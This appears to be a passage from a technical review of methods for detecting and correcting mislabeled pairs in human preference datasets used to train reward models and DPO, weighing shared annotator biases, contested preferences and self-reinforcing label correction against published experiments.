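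Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment with the same kind of crowd workers, the researchers planted answers to the wrong prompt, and the workers rated these below the alternative more than 97% of the time. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers consider good. The workers also made another shared error. They marked the planted answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their judgment of the details.

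This is good evidence of a systematic bias, but it doesn't measure wrong preference labels. The workers marked errors and rated answers from 1 to 5 rather than choosing between two answers, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks may be biased. Overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but the researchers point out that good answers may also sound more assertive. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did, so a confident falsehood could easily win a comparison.

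Evidence on formatting, length and flattery is harder to interpret because it usually shows what annotators favor without establishing which answer was better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, for example, found that when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Even if every error rate is below one half, the formula above allows the answer with the list to be better in anywhere from about 31% to 100% of those pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* collected evidence on long and sycophantic answers in 2026, but it leaves the same question open wherever it records only people's choices. Wu found that reward models rely more on length as random flips increase, which doesn't settle the question either, because the added errors don't have to favor length to have this effect. The dead links in Anthropic's data are a clearer case, since anyone can check whether a link works.

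### Could most errors still be random slips?

Shared errors could therefore ruin detection, but Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence that they may be rare. They studied the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 images. In that version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the correct labels and another on the noisy ones, using the same image features, and compared their predictions. From this they conjecture that the most common human label is misleading for at most 4% of the images. The classifier trained on the noisy labels was still right about 95.7% of the time.

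That result may not carry over to preference pairs. With ten categories, annotators can spread their mistakes over nine wrong answers, so the right answer can remain the most common even if most labels are wrong. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so that answer becomes the most common once more than half the labels are wrong. People are also more likely to share a tendency to trust a confident tone than a tendency to mistake a truck for a ship.

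In the Fudan study, GPT-4 agreed with nearly all of the highest-margin labels, which is more direct evidence on this question. Such agreement would be very unlikely if annotators had misjudged most of those pairs and GPT-4 had judged them correctly. But it is weak evidence about biases that GPT-4 shares with the annotators, which are the ones that matter here.

The number of flags doesn't measure how common shared errors are. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 pairs mixes groups like those in world A with groups like those in world B. An ideal held-out model flags 200 labels whatever the proportion of each.

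| Pairs in misleading groups | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 224 | 96% | 86% |
| 30% | 380 | 70% | 37% |
| 100% | 800 | 0% | 0% |

If 4% of preference pairs were in misleading groups, as with the image labels, held-out scoring would still work well. If 30% were, most of its flags would still be correct, but it would miss nearly two thirds of the errors.

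Checking the labels that the model does not flag would distinguish these cases. In this example, the share of unflagged labels that are wrong equals the share of pairs in misleading groups. If reviewers checked 200 random unflagged labels by looking up facts and testing links, they would expect to find about 8 errors in the 4% case and 60 in the 30% case. Reviewers who judged by general impression might repeat the original mistakes.

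Researchers could also test a suspected bias directly by writing answers with the same content but a different length, tone or format and asking annotators to compare them. If padding an answer makes annotators choose it more often, random slips can't explain the preference.

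## Is a flagged label an error, or a close or contested choice?

Annotators disagree, so a reward model would flag correct labels even if it had never trained on the labels it checks and predicted exactly what share of annotators prefers each answer. If 73% of them prefer the first of two answers and 27% prefer the second, a label for the second could come from one of the 27% or from a slip by one of the 73%, and the two labels would look identical.

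### The limit with one label per pair

Luo and colleagues calculated how often even this perfect model must go wrong. In their setup, an annotator picks an answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the pair's true margin d. The dataset then records either that choice or, if the label is a flip, the opposite one. The detector knows d and sees a single label. If flips are as likely as faithful labels, its smallest possible error rate is

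1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The best rule is to flag every label that contradicts the true margin, d. The rule fails whenever the annotator preferred the less popular answer, because it then flags the label if it was recorded faithfully and misses it if it was flipped. Its error rate is therefore the share of annotators who prefer that answer, which is 27% at d = 1, 12% at d = 2 and 2% at d = 4. At d = 0 the rate is 50%, which is no better than chance.

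Luo and colleagues also proved that, as a dataset of n pairs grows, a detector becomes almost certain to find every flip with no false alarms. This holds if every true margin is at least (1 + c) log n, where c is any fixed positive number. At such margins, the chance of an error on any one pair is at most 1/n^(1+c), so the chance of an error anywhere in the dataset is at most 1/n^c.

They also proved a converse. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below a fixed bound, and each label independently has a 50% chance of being a flip, then every method's probability of a perfect result falls to zero as the number of pairs grows. For example, if 1% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF had a true margin of 4, the chance of correctly classifying all the labels in that 1% would be less than one in a trillion.

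Both results assume that the pairs are independent, that each has one label, and that each label is either faithful or fully reversed. The first result also assumes that the detector has access to the true margins. Luo and colleagues note that if an annotator is only partly reliable on a pair, researchers need repeated labels or further assumptions to determine how reliable the annotator is on that pair.

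For HH-RLHF, log n is about 12. At that margin, only one annotator in about 160,000 would prefer the worse answer, and few pairs of model answers can be that clear-cut. But cleaning a dataset doesn't require finding every flip, so the error rate for a single label is the more useful result.

### What a flag means when flips are rare

Flips are usually much less common than faithful labels, which makes each flag less reliable. The table shows what the perfect model would find in 1,000 pairs at each margin if 10% of the labels were flips.

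| True margin | Annotators who prefer the better answer | Labels flagged | Flips among them | Honest choices among them | Chance that a flag is a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 315 | 73 | 242 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 195 | 88 | 107 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 98% | 114 | 98 | 16 | 0.86 |

At a margin of 1, the model flags 73 of the 100 flipped labels, but more than three quarters of its flags are on honest choices, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Reversing every flagged label would correct 73 labels and make 242 honest ones wrong. Leaving every label alone would be better, since only the original 100 would be wrong.

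The odds that a flagged label is a flip rather than an honest choice are e^d × ε/(1 − ε), where d is the margin between the two answers and ε is the share of flips in the dataset. The odds are even when the share of annotators who honestly prefer the worse answer equals ε. With 10% flips, a flagged label is therefore more likely to be a flip only if more than 90% of annotators honestly prefer the better answer, which corresponds to a margin above about 2.2.

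The table uses true margins, which someone cleaning a dataset doesn't have. An ideal model trained on the flipped labels would shrink true margins of 1, 2 and 4 to 0.78, 1.42 and 2.05. A model margin of −2 is therefore stronger evidence of a flip than the table suggests, provided the model is ideal.

### Is an honest minority choice noise?

The calculation counts a label as correct if it records what the annotator preferred. If the dataset is instead meant to record what most annotators prefer, all of the perfect model's flags are correct and the detection limit disappears.

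Pan and colleagues take this second view. They count it as noise, for example, when annotators who value emotional validation choose a supportive answer but the "true preference" is for a more practical one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* likewise presents the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab as a noise ratio, although a note to the table describes those labels as only potentially noisy.

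There are good practical reasons to use a single standard. An assistant with no information about its user has to give one answer, and a developer may reasonably want that answer to follow written guidelines rather than the taste of whoever labeled the pair. Some prompts also set the standard. *RE-PO* (2025), which introduces a training method that estimates how trustworthy each label is, describes a case where the user asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and no other text. The chosen answer starts with the right number but continues with a long series of invented problems and solutions, some of them wrong. The method gave this label a confidence of about 0.037. A preference for chattier answers wouldn't make the label right, because the user had ruled out extra text.

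One reason to keep minority choices is that they help a reward model learn how strong a preference is. At a true margin of 1, annotators split 73 to 27, and the model can learn from that split that the better answer is only slightly better. Reversing all the minority labels would change the split to 100 to 0, so the ideal margin would grow without limit and the model would learn to treat a mild preference like an obvious one.

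The majority also depends on who does the labeling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard method assumes the same preference probabilities for every annotator. Ignoring real differences between annotators can bias the estimated rewards and produce a model that doesn't suit its intended users well. If a company hires mostly people who like long answers, a single standard defines correct labels by their taste.

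Zhang and colleagues support the plural view with evidence on why annotators disagree. They attribute more than 75% of the disagreements they examined at least partly to factors such as length, technical depth or an underspecified prompt. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request.

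Whether a flagged label is an error depends on the instructions the annotators were given. Anthropic let the HH-RLHF crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so a label that reflects a minority taste is hard to call an error in that dataset. The labels that favor dead links are easier to reject because they go against the workers' instructions. If a company gives its annotators detailed rules, many more contradictions are real errors, but confirming them requires comparing the labels with the rules rather than with a reward model's scores.

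### Close pairs and contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model's margin would be small both when everyone considers two answers about equally good and when half the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other. In practice, margins seem to shrink more reliably for the first kind of pair than for the second. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 when most of them called the pair a tie. But on contested pairs, the models' margins were similar to those on pairs with a clear winner.

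The researchers then tested whether small margins could identify pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences. The AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, and training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help. The table above is therefore less useful in practice. The perfect model's flags become reliable at large margins because annotators nearly all agree on those pairs, but a real model can also produce a large margin when annotators are deeply divided.

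That is consistent with the Fudan study, in which GPT-4 agreed with high-margin labels much more often than with low-margin ones. GPT-4 gave one verdict per pair, so its agreement with a label is weak evidence of how many people would have chosen differently.

Zhang and colleagues did better with models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score. A large variance suggests that people will disagree about the answer. These models ranked answers as accurately as ordinary reward models and identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the distribution of annotators' ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These are still weak detectors, and training them took several judgments per pair, which HH-RLHF doesn't have.

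### Labels without a stable preference behind them

Some flagged labels may reflect the lack of a settled preference rather than an error or a minority view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled preference to report. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change the answers.

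In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to judgments made up on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

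These 44 cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for inconsistency. A changed score also doesn't always mean a changed ranking, since the person might have scored a competing answer differently too. Still, the cases illustrate an ambiguity in the Bradley-Terry formula, where a preference rate of 73% could mean that 73% of people always choose the first answer or that each person chooses it 73% of the time. If each person's choice varies, a label for the other answer doesn't represent a minority, and the same annotator might well reverse it the next day.

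Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to train on such variation. Someone who chooses an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and the data can record that. They object when people have no preference at all or choose based on irrelevant details such as the order of the answers, and reversing those labels would not correct them.

Inconsistency doesn't always average out, either. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. A reward model could mistake these lower ratings for a more permissive set of values. The paper acknowledges that some of the inconsistency could be inattention, but it appeared even among annotators who had passed attention checks.

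### What people find when they read the pairs

Yeh and colleagues, whose three relabelers judged 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, also used the relabelers' notes to identify six sources of unreliable labels. The table gives each source's share of the pairs on which the relabelers disagreed, and its share of the pairs for which they judged both answers bad.

| Source | Example | Low agreement | Both answers bad |
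|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling mistake | The chosen answer returns to board games when the user wants other ideas | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question with little context | Two different lists of things to do in San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | One answer asks about the user's budget, and the other names an e-book program | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people in a new city | 37% | 0% |
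| Harmful advice in both answers | Both help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | Neither answer understands a joke about the number seven | 4% | 36% |

Reversing the label is clearly right only for the first source. A good reward model should give most of the other pairs margins near zero, where a small estimation error can produce a flag. So with a cutoff at zero, many flags will come from pairs with no right label.

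But mistakes are probably more common among flags than the 2% suggests. The table leaves out the quarter of the sample in which most relabelers judged the rejected answer better, and those pairs most resemble a detector's strongest flags. The relabelers' agreement was also only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers usually counted a pair without notes as a mistake, assuming the error was too obvious to need explaining.

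*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used models instead of human readers to examine the whole HH-RLHF dataset. It compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The first, trained on three other datasets, agreed with 57% of the HH-RLHF labels. The second, also trained on HH-RLHF, agreed with 74%. It disagreed with the other 26% despite having trained on them, close to the Fudan ensemble's 25%.

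GPT-4 Turbo then marked whether each answer was helpful and whether it was harmless, which gave a second judgment on some of the pairs.

| Reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label both times | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only afterwards | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed only before | 8% | 47% |
| Contradicted the label both times | 18% | 34% |

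GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same marks in 73% of all pairs, so the agreement rates must refer only to the other 27%. They therefore don't show that most of the persistent contradictions are labeling errors. If ties were equally common among the contradicted pairs, then out of every 100 of them, GPT-4 Turbo would score the answers equally in 73, agree with the reward model in about 17 and agree with the human label in about 10. The true share of ties among these pairs is probably higher, since Revel and colleagues found that the reward model tended to contradict labels when the two answers were similar.

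Yes-or-no marks are crude, so some of those ties must hide real differences in quality. GPT-4 Turbo also needed a rule for choosing between a more helpful answer and a less harmful one, and the researchers say it favored the less harmful one. An annotator who preferred the more helpful answer would appear to have made a mistake. Still, when the researchers read pairs themselves, they often found the two answers indistinguishable. Both studies suggest that a minority of the labels a reward model contradicts are errors.

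### Dropping the hardest pairs

If most flagged pairs are close or contested, leaving them out of training might work better than reversing their labels. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, but they argue that many of these pairs have correct labels and are too difficult for the model.

Selective DPO first splits the data in half at random, trains a DPO model on each half, and uses each model to compute losses on the other half. The researchers did this for three random splits, which gave six models and three held-out losses per pair. They then ranked the pairs by average loss and trained the final model only on the easiest ones. This difficulty ranking is essentially the same as a ranking by how suspect each label is.

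The ranking was stable across 40 training runs. The researchers used four models and different subsets of the data, and the models learned the 300 test pairs in much the same order each time. So the ranking reflects something about the pairs rather than the luck of one run, but wrong labels would produce a stable ranking too.

Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, presenting the pairs from easiest to hardest. Performance improved at first, then declined once training reached the hard pairs. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order worked about as well as training on them in sorted order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, dropping the hardest half of the UltraFeedback data raised the win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for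 a Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama 3 model. Models trained with Selective DPO tend to write longer answers, which can raise scores on this benchmark, but the gains remained substantial after a correction for length.

To test whether wrong labels caused the decline, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. Performance declined as before, so they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs with the sorted ones didn't prevent the decline either.

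Reversing 40% of the labels is a poor test for errors, though, because it can help only if more than half of the labels it reverses are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels, 200 of them wrong, and the ranking puts 150 of the wrong ones among the hardest 400. Reversing those 400 would correct 150 labels but make 250 correct ones wrong, raising the total number of wrong labels from 200 to 300.

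| Treatment of the hardest 400 pairs | Labels left | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Reverse them | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Drop them | 600 | 50 | 8% |

If a third of the labels in the hardest 40% of pairs are wrong, dropping those pairs can help and reversing their labels can hurt, even when wrong labels do all the damage and the ranking is good at finding them. Gao and colleagues' result therefore rules out a hardest 40% made up mostly of errors, but not one in which a third of the labels are wrong. That 40% may even have included labels the models agreed with. If the models agreed with 70% of held-out labels, only 30% of the pairs had negative margins, so the models agreed with a quarter of the labels that were reversed. The Fudan researchers did report gains from reversing labels, but they reversed only the lowest 10%.

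Ties would also explain the pattern. When two answers deserve the same score, reversing the label doesn't help, but dropping the pair stops training from pushing their scores apart.

Another test supports Gao and colleagues more strongly. They reversed only the UltraFeedback labels that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, flagged as wrong. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama 3, far less than with Selective DPO. If ArmoRM finds most of the errors, then errors can't account for most of Selective DPO's improvement, but ArmoRM would miss many errors if it shares the biases behind the original labels.

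### Difficulty or better detection?

The main evidence for the difficulty explanation comes from models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on growing shares of the sorted Argilla data and fitted a curve to the results. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. They conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs.

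But each model apparently used its own ranking, and larger models may also be better at detecting errors. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. A perfect ranking would put all of them at the end, so the best share of the data to train on would be about 85%. A weaker ranking would scatter them, so some would appear much earlier. If larger models rank better, the best share would rise with model size even if no pair were too difficult for any of the models. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when trained on pairs sorted by the 3-billion-parameter model than on pairs sorted by its own ranking, as both explanations predict.

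The difficult pairs seem to be a mixture of wrong labels and correct labels on hard tasks. Gao and colleagues print three examples from near the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to fall, and all three have correct labels but require skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. They describe the pairs at the very end of the ranking as likely mislabeled, unlike the rest of the data or conceptually complex. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a short headline. The rejected answer supplies it, while the chosen answer adds a long description of the ferry route that the headline mentions.

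Dropping pairs also lowered the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO, 14.5% after Selective DPO with half of the data, and 28.6% with 60% of the data. The researchers attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format, but they also note that the excluded pairs contained much of the mathematics. A person cleaning the dataset by this ranking would have thrown out useful, correctly labeled pairs along with the errors.

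Other researchers recommend keeping the close pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with a small gap between the two answers' implied rewards, on the theory that a model learns most from pairs it can barely distinguish. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues that ambiguous pairs are useful, but only with a training method that accounts for their difficulty. Both papers suggest that a pair with a margin near zero can be worth keeping even when its label is uncertain, but neither justifies trusting a label with a strongly negative margin.

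Experts could test Gao and colleagues' difficulty explanation more directly by relabeling the Argilla pairs between the 64th and 81st percentiles, which helped the largest model but not the smallest. If nearly all of those labels were correct, the explanation would be much more convincing. If many were wrong, the larger model's advantage would have to come from something else, such as a greater tolerance for noise.

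## How many planted errors are found when a model corrects labels as it trains?

The detectors described so far train on the labels as recorded. Other methods correct labels during training. When the model's margin contradicts a label, they reduce that label's influence, drop the pair or train on the reversed label. This can catch a wrong label before the model memorizes it. But the model learns partly from its own earlier judgments, so one mistaken correction can make another look more justified.

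### How a doubt confirms itself

Suppose a method gives each label a trust t between 0 and 1. It multiplies the usual log loss by t and adds the loss for the reversed label, multiplied by 1 − t. The pair then pushes on its own margin with strength t − σ(margin). At full trust this is the ordinary push toward the recorded label. When t falls below the probability that the model gives the label, the push changes sign and lowers the margin further. The earlier approximation for in-sample margins becomes

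m_new ≈ m_out + κ(t − σ(m_new))

Here m_out is again the held-out margin, and κ is how strongly the pair influences its own prediction. In this example, the method sets the trust in each label to t = σ(2m), where m is the margin from the previous round. The three pairs below all have a margin of −0.5 early in training, so each label starts with a trust of 27%.

| Pair | Held-out margin | κ | First margin | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
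|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | −1.2 | 10 | −0.50 | −1.07 | −1.69 | −2.03 |
| Right label, unusual pair | +0.3 | 10 | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.69 | −0.79 |
| Right label, ordinary pair | +0.3 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.06 | +0.26 | +0.34 |

The first row could be the board-game pair. With κ = 10, ordinary training would have raised its margin to +1.17 and hidden the error. Correction lowers the margin instead, and trust in the label falls to 11%, then 3%, then 2%.

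In the second row, the label is right and the rest of the dataset mildly supports it, but the half-trained model happened to rank the pair wrongly. Because the pair has few similar neighbors, training mostly on the reversed label lowers its margin each round until the margin settles near −1.19. The label looks more suspicious after three rounds than it did at the start, although there is no new evidence. The pair in the third row has enough similar neighbors to undo the same early mistake.

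These calculations hold the rest of the dataset fixed, but when a method corrects many similar pairs at once, the held-out margins move too. In the earlier group, 74% of labels favor the direct answer and the ideal margin is 1.05. The rule t = σ(2m) gives every pair in that group a target of 89% for the direct answer, regardless of the pair's own label. The ideal margin then doubles to about 2.1, and repeating the correction raises it to 4.2 and then 8.4. This strengthens a correct ranking if the minority labels were slips, but if they were honest choices, or the only correct labels in a group with a shared error, the method has removed the evidence against its own ranking.

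The loop is this strong only because the rule gives the model's predictions more weight than the model's own probabilities justify. With t = σ(m), the group's margin would stay at 1.05, but real methods have to deal with the stronger loop. Luo and colleagues note that margins grow as a DPO model trains, and grow faster when contradicted labels get less weight, so a fixed penalty flags an ever larger share of the dataset.

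### Ways to slow the loop

*Two Minds Better Than One* describes collaborative reward modeling, in which two reward models train side by side and choose each other's training pairs. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. A model's mistake can deprive its partner of a useful pair, but it doesn't feed straight back into the model's own training. Each epoch also orders the pairs from large margins to small ones. This keeps the two models at a similar level, because the researchers found that unevenly trained partners can pass errors to each other.

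Both models learn from the same labels, so they can pick up the same systematic errors, though their random mistakes may differ. If crowd workers regularly favored answers with dead links, both models would soon learn to predict those labels and would select them for each other's training. Using models from different families helps only a little. A Llama model and a Qwen model of about 3 billion parameters each reached 78.76 on RewardBench, against 77.63 for two Llama models and 77.22 for two Qwen models. The user also has to specify what share of pairs to drop. The researchers suggest estimating it by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the dataset, which adds evidence from outside the original labels.

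*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses a single model and starts correcting labels only after running ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training. It then subtracts a running average from each margin and divides by a running standard deviation. The result, z, determines three weights, for the possibilities that the label is clean, that it is flipped, or that the two responses are tied. A high z favors clean, a low z favors flipped, and the weight for a tie is highest when z is near zero. The loss is a mixture of the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label and a term that discourages a large margin in either direction. The method corrects a pair less when no weight is clearly larger than the other two.

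PLC-DPO also treats the three weights as constants when it calculates the gradient, so the model can't reduce its loss within an update by reclassifying a pair instead of learning from it. The wider loop remains, because the next update uses new weights from the changed model. PLC-DPO normally trains for one epoch, so no pair goes through three rounds of its own, but the loop can still run through similar pairs, as it did in the group of 1,000.

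Because the method subtracts the average margin, a pair with a positive but below-average margin gets a negative z, and the method leans toward calling its label flipped. If the three possibilities start with equal weight, a pair one standard deviation below the average gets a flip weight of 0.91, even if the model agrees with its label.

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, avoids this by dividing margins by their typical spread without subtracting the average. It gives each label a reliability weight w between 1, which keeps the label, and 0, which reverses it. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the label's probability becomes wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), so a weight of 1/2 ignores the label. A penalty on low weights keeps w at exactly 1 for labels that the model's predictions match or only mildly contradict.

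The shape of the penalty determines whether the loop stops. The penalty rises as a label's weight falls, then levels off, so even a complete reversal has a finite penalty. For example, if the model contradicts a label by two spreads and the cutoff is one, the first update lowers the label's weight to 0.73. If the margin then stays the same and the penalty levels off early, the weight falls to 0.65 and 0.61 in the next two updates, and eventually to 0. With the penalty that Luo and colleagues used for language models, which levels off later, the weight settles at about 0.71. Their proof that the method works covers only a fixed number of rounds, and its error bound grows with each round, so it gives no reason to expect that more rounds help.

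*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes FA-DPO, which trains a small logistic regression alongside the language model to predict the probability that a label is flipped. The regression uses six features: the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implied rewards. These features are the same whichever answer the annotator chose, so the regression can't single out individual labels that disagree with the model. It can only learn which kinds of pair have labels that often seem wrong. FA-DPO ignores a label when the predicted flip probability is 50%, and trains in the opposite direction when it is higher. If the regression wrongly predicts a probability above 50% for some kind of pair, FA-DPO will reverse the correct labels on those pairs along with the wrong ones.

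The theory behind FA-DPO shows how hard it is to avoid the circularity. One theorem shows that training recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate. Another shows that the flip model converges quickly if the language model already predicts the true preferences. Neither shows that the two models improve when both start out wrong.

A small set of clean labels could show which training labels to trust. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) prove in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that, under idealized conditions, weights tuned on clean labels let DPO recover the preferences it would have learned without noise. Because clean labels are expensive, they then replace them with a consistency test. They translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the model ranks the two answers the same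 way under both versions. This discourages judgments that depend on a prompt's exact wording. But a model that always prefers the longer answer would pass the test, and the proof doesn't apply to this version because it requires clean labels.

### Does the loop run away in practice?

*Two Minds Better Than One* provides the clearest evidence of harm. It compares three ways of choosing pairs when training 3-billion-parameter reward models on HH-RLHF with planted flips. In the first, a single model used every pair, in the same order from easy to hard. In the second, a single model dropped the pairs on which its own loss was highest. In the third, two models chose pairs for each other. The table gives the RewardBench scores for all three.

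| Who chooses the pairs | No planted flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one; the model uses all of them | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| The model itself | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| The other model | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

A model that filtered its own data did worse than one that didn't filter at all, and the gap was widest with 40% flips. Dropping useful hard pairs can't fully explain this, since peer selection also drops high-loss pairs and improved the score. Without planted flips, the two collaborating models scored 76.42 and 77.63 individually, while averaging two independently trained reward models scored only 68.79, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having two models.

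Cho and colleagues tested for self-confirmation by changing the length of the warm-up. If correcting labels reinforced the model's early mistakes, a longer period of ordinary training beforehand should improve detection. With 20% of labels flipped, they extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training, and the AUROC for finding the planted flips rose from 0.731 to 0.734.

That result is reassuring only about the earliest part of training. With the short warm-up, only 1.9% of all the correction the method applied came in the first 20% of training, so the longer warm-up removed very little of it. A longer warm-up also can't reveal a shared error, because the model would learn that error during the warm-up too. A stronger test would compare PLC-DPO's flip scores with the margins of an ordinary DPO model trained on the same corrupted data. If the model's corrections reinforce its own mistakes,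 the ordinary model might find more of the flips.

The other test of PLC-DPO used an independent reward model, which disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs without planted flips. PLC-DPO's flip score predicted those disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779, so the score does not just reflect the model's own training history. The labels it flags may still be correct, because two reward models can share a preference for the same kind of answer.

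Correcting labels too early made FA-DPO's models less accurate. Xu and colleagues trained models on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with stronger chosen answers, after flipping 20% of the labels. Without a warm-up, the models ranked 77.0% to 85.0% of clean test pairs correctly, depending on how often training switched between the language model and the flip model. With a warm-up, they ranked 96.8% to 98.6% correctly. These results are compatible with PLC-DPO's, because PLC-DPO's confidence rule already kept early corrections small.

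### What an AUROC of 0.731 finds

In the test with 20% planted flips, PLC-DPO gave the flipped labels an average flip score of 0.473 and the others 0.197, but the two distributions overlap. If both are normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.731 puts their means 0.87 standard deviations apart. Under this assumption, flagging the most suspicious labels in a set of 1,000, of which 200 are flipped, would give the following results.

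| Labels flagged | Flips among them | Precision | Recall | Wrong labels after reversing all flagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 58% | 14% | 192 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 25% | 200 |
| 200 | 85 | 42% | 42% | 230 |

Flagging 200 labels, the same as the number of flips, gives a precision of about 42%, roughly twice that of random flagging. Reversing all 200 would leave the dataset with more errors than before, and reversing only the top 100 would leave the number of errors unchanged. If just 10% of labels were flipped, flagging the top 10% would give a precision of about 29%. This could help people decide which pairs to check first, but it isn't precise enough to justify reversing labels automatically. That may be why most of these methods mix the two labels rather than choosing one.

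A tied pair can also get a high flip score. Cho and colleagues built a set in which 30% of the pairs had two answers with equal ratings, listed in random order. A PLC-DPO model that had never trained on these ties gave them an average flip score of 0.194 and an average tie score of 0.094. The flip score also identified the ties slightly better than the tie score did, with an AUROC of 0.659 against 0.619.

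Detection was much worse in another experiment in the same paper, in which Cho and colleagues planted flips on what they call hard pairs and again ranked the labels by flip score.

| Hard-pair flips | Average score, planted flips | Average score, other labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

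With 5% of labels flipped, the method scored the planted flips as much less suspicious than the other labels. The paper warns that the other labels contain natural errors, so this AUROC doesn't measure the accuracy of the corrections. But if the flips were random, natural errors alone would pull the AUROC toward 0.5, not far below it. The results make more sense if the model already favored the response labeled as worse in the hard pairs. Flipping such a label makes it match the model's preference, and some of the planted flips may even have corrected real errors. As the share of flips grew, they would have had to include more ordinary pairs, which would explain the rising AUROC. Whatever the cause, the figure of 0.731 applies to one kind of planted error, not to PLC-DPO in general.

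### From clear-cut flips to a language model

Luo and colleagues also used their simulations to compare detectors. They reversed 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only comparisons whose true margin exceeded a threshold. Besides RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, they tested trimmed logistic regression, which leaves out the worst-fitting comparisons, and a mean-shift method, which can add a separate correction to each margin.

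| Method | Recall, margins of at least 1.5 | Precision | Recall, margins of at least 4.5 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 70% | 83% | 98% | 94% |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 73% | 82% | 98% | 97% |
| PLC-DPO | 95% | 30% | 100% | 37% |
| Mean-shift method | 96% | 22% | 100% | 18% |

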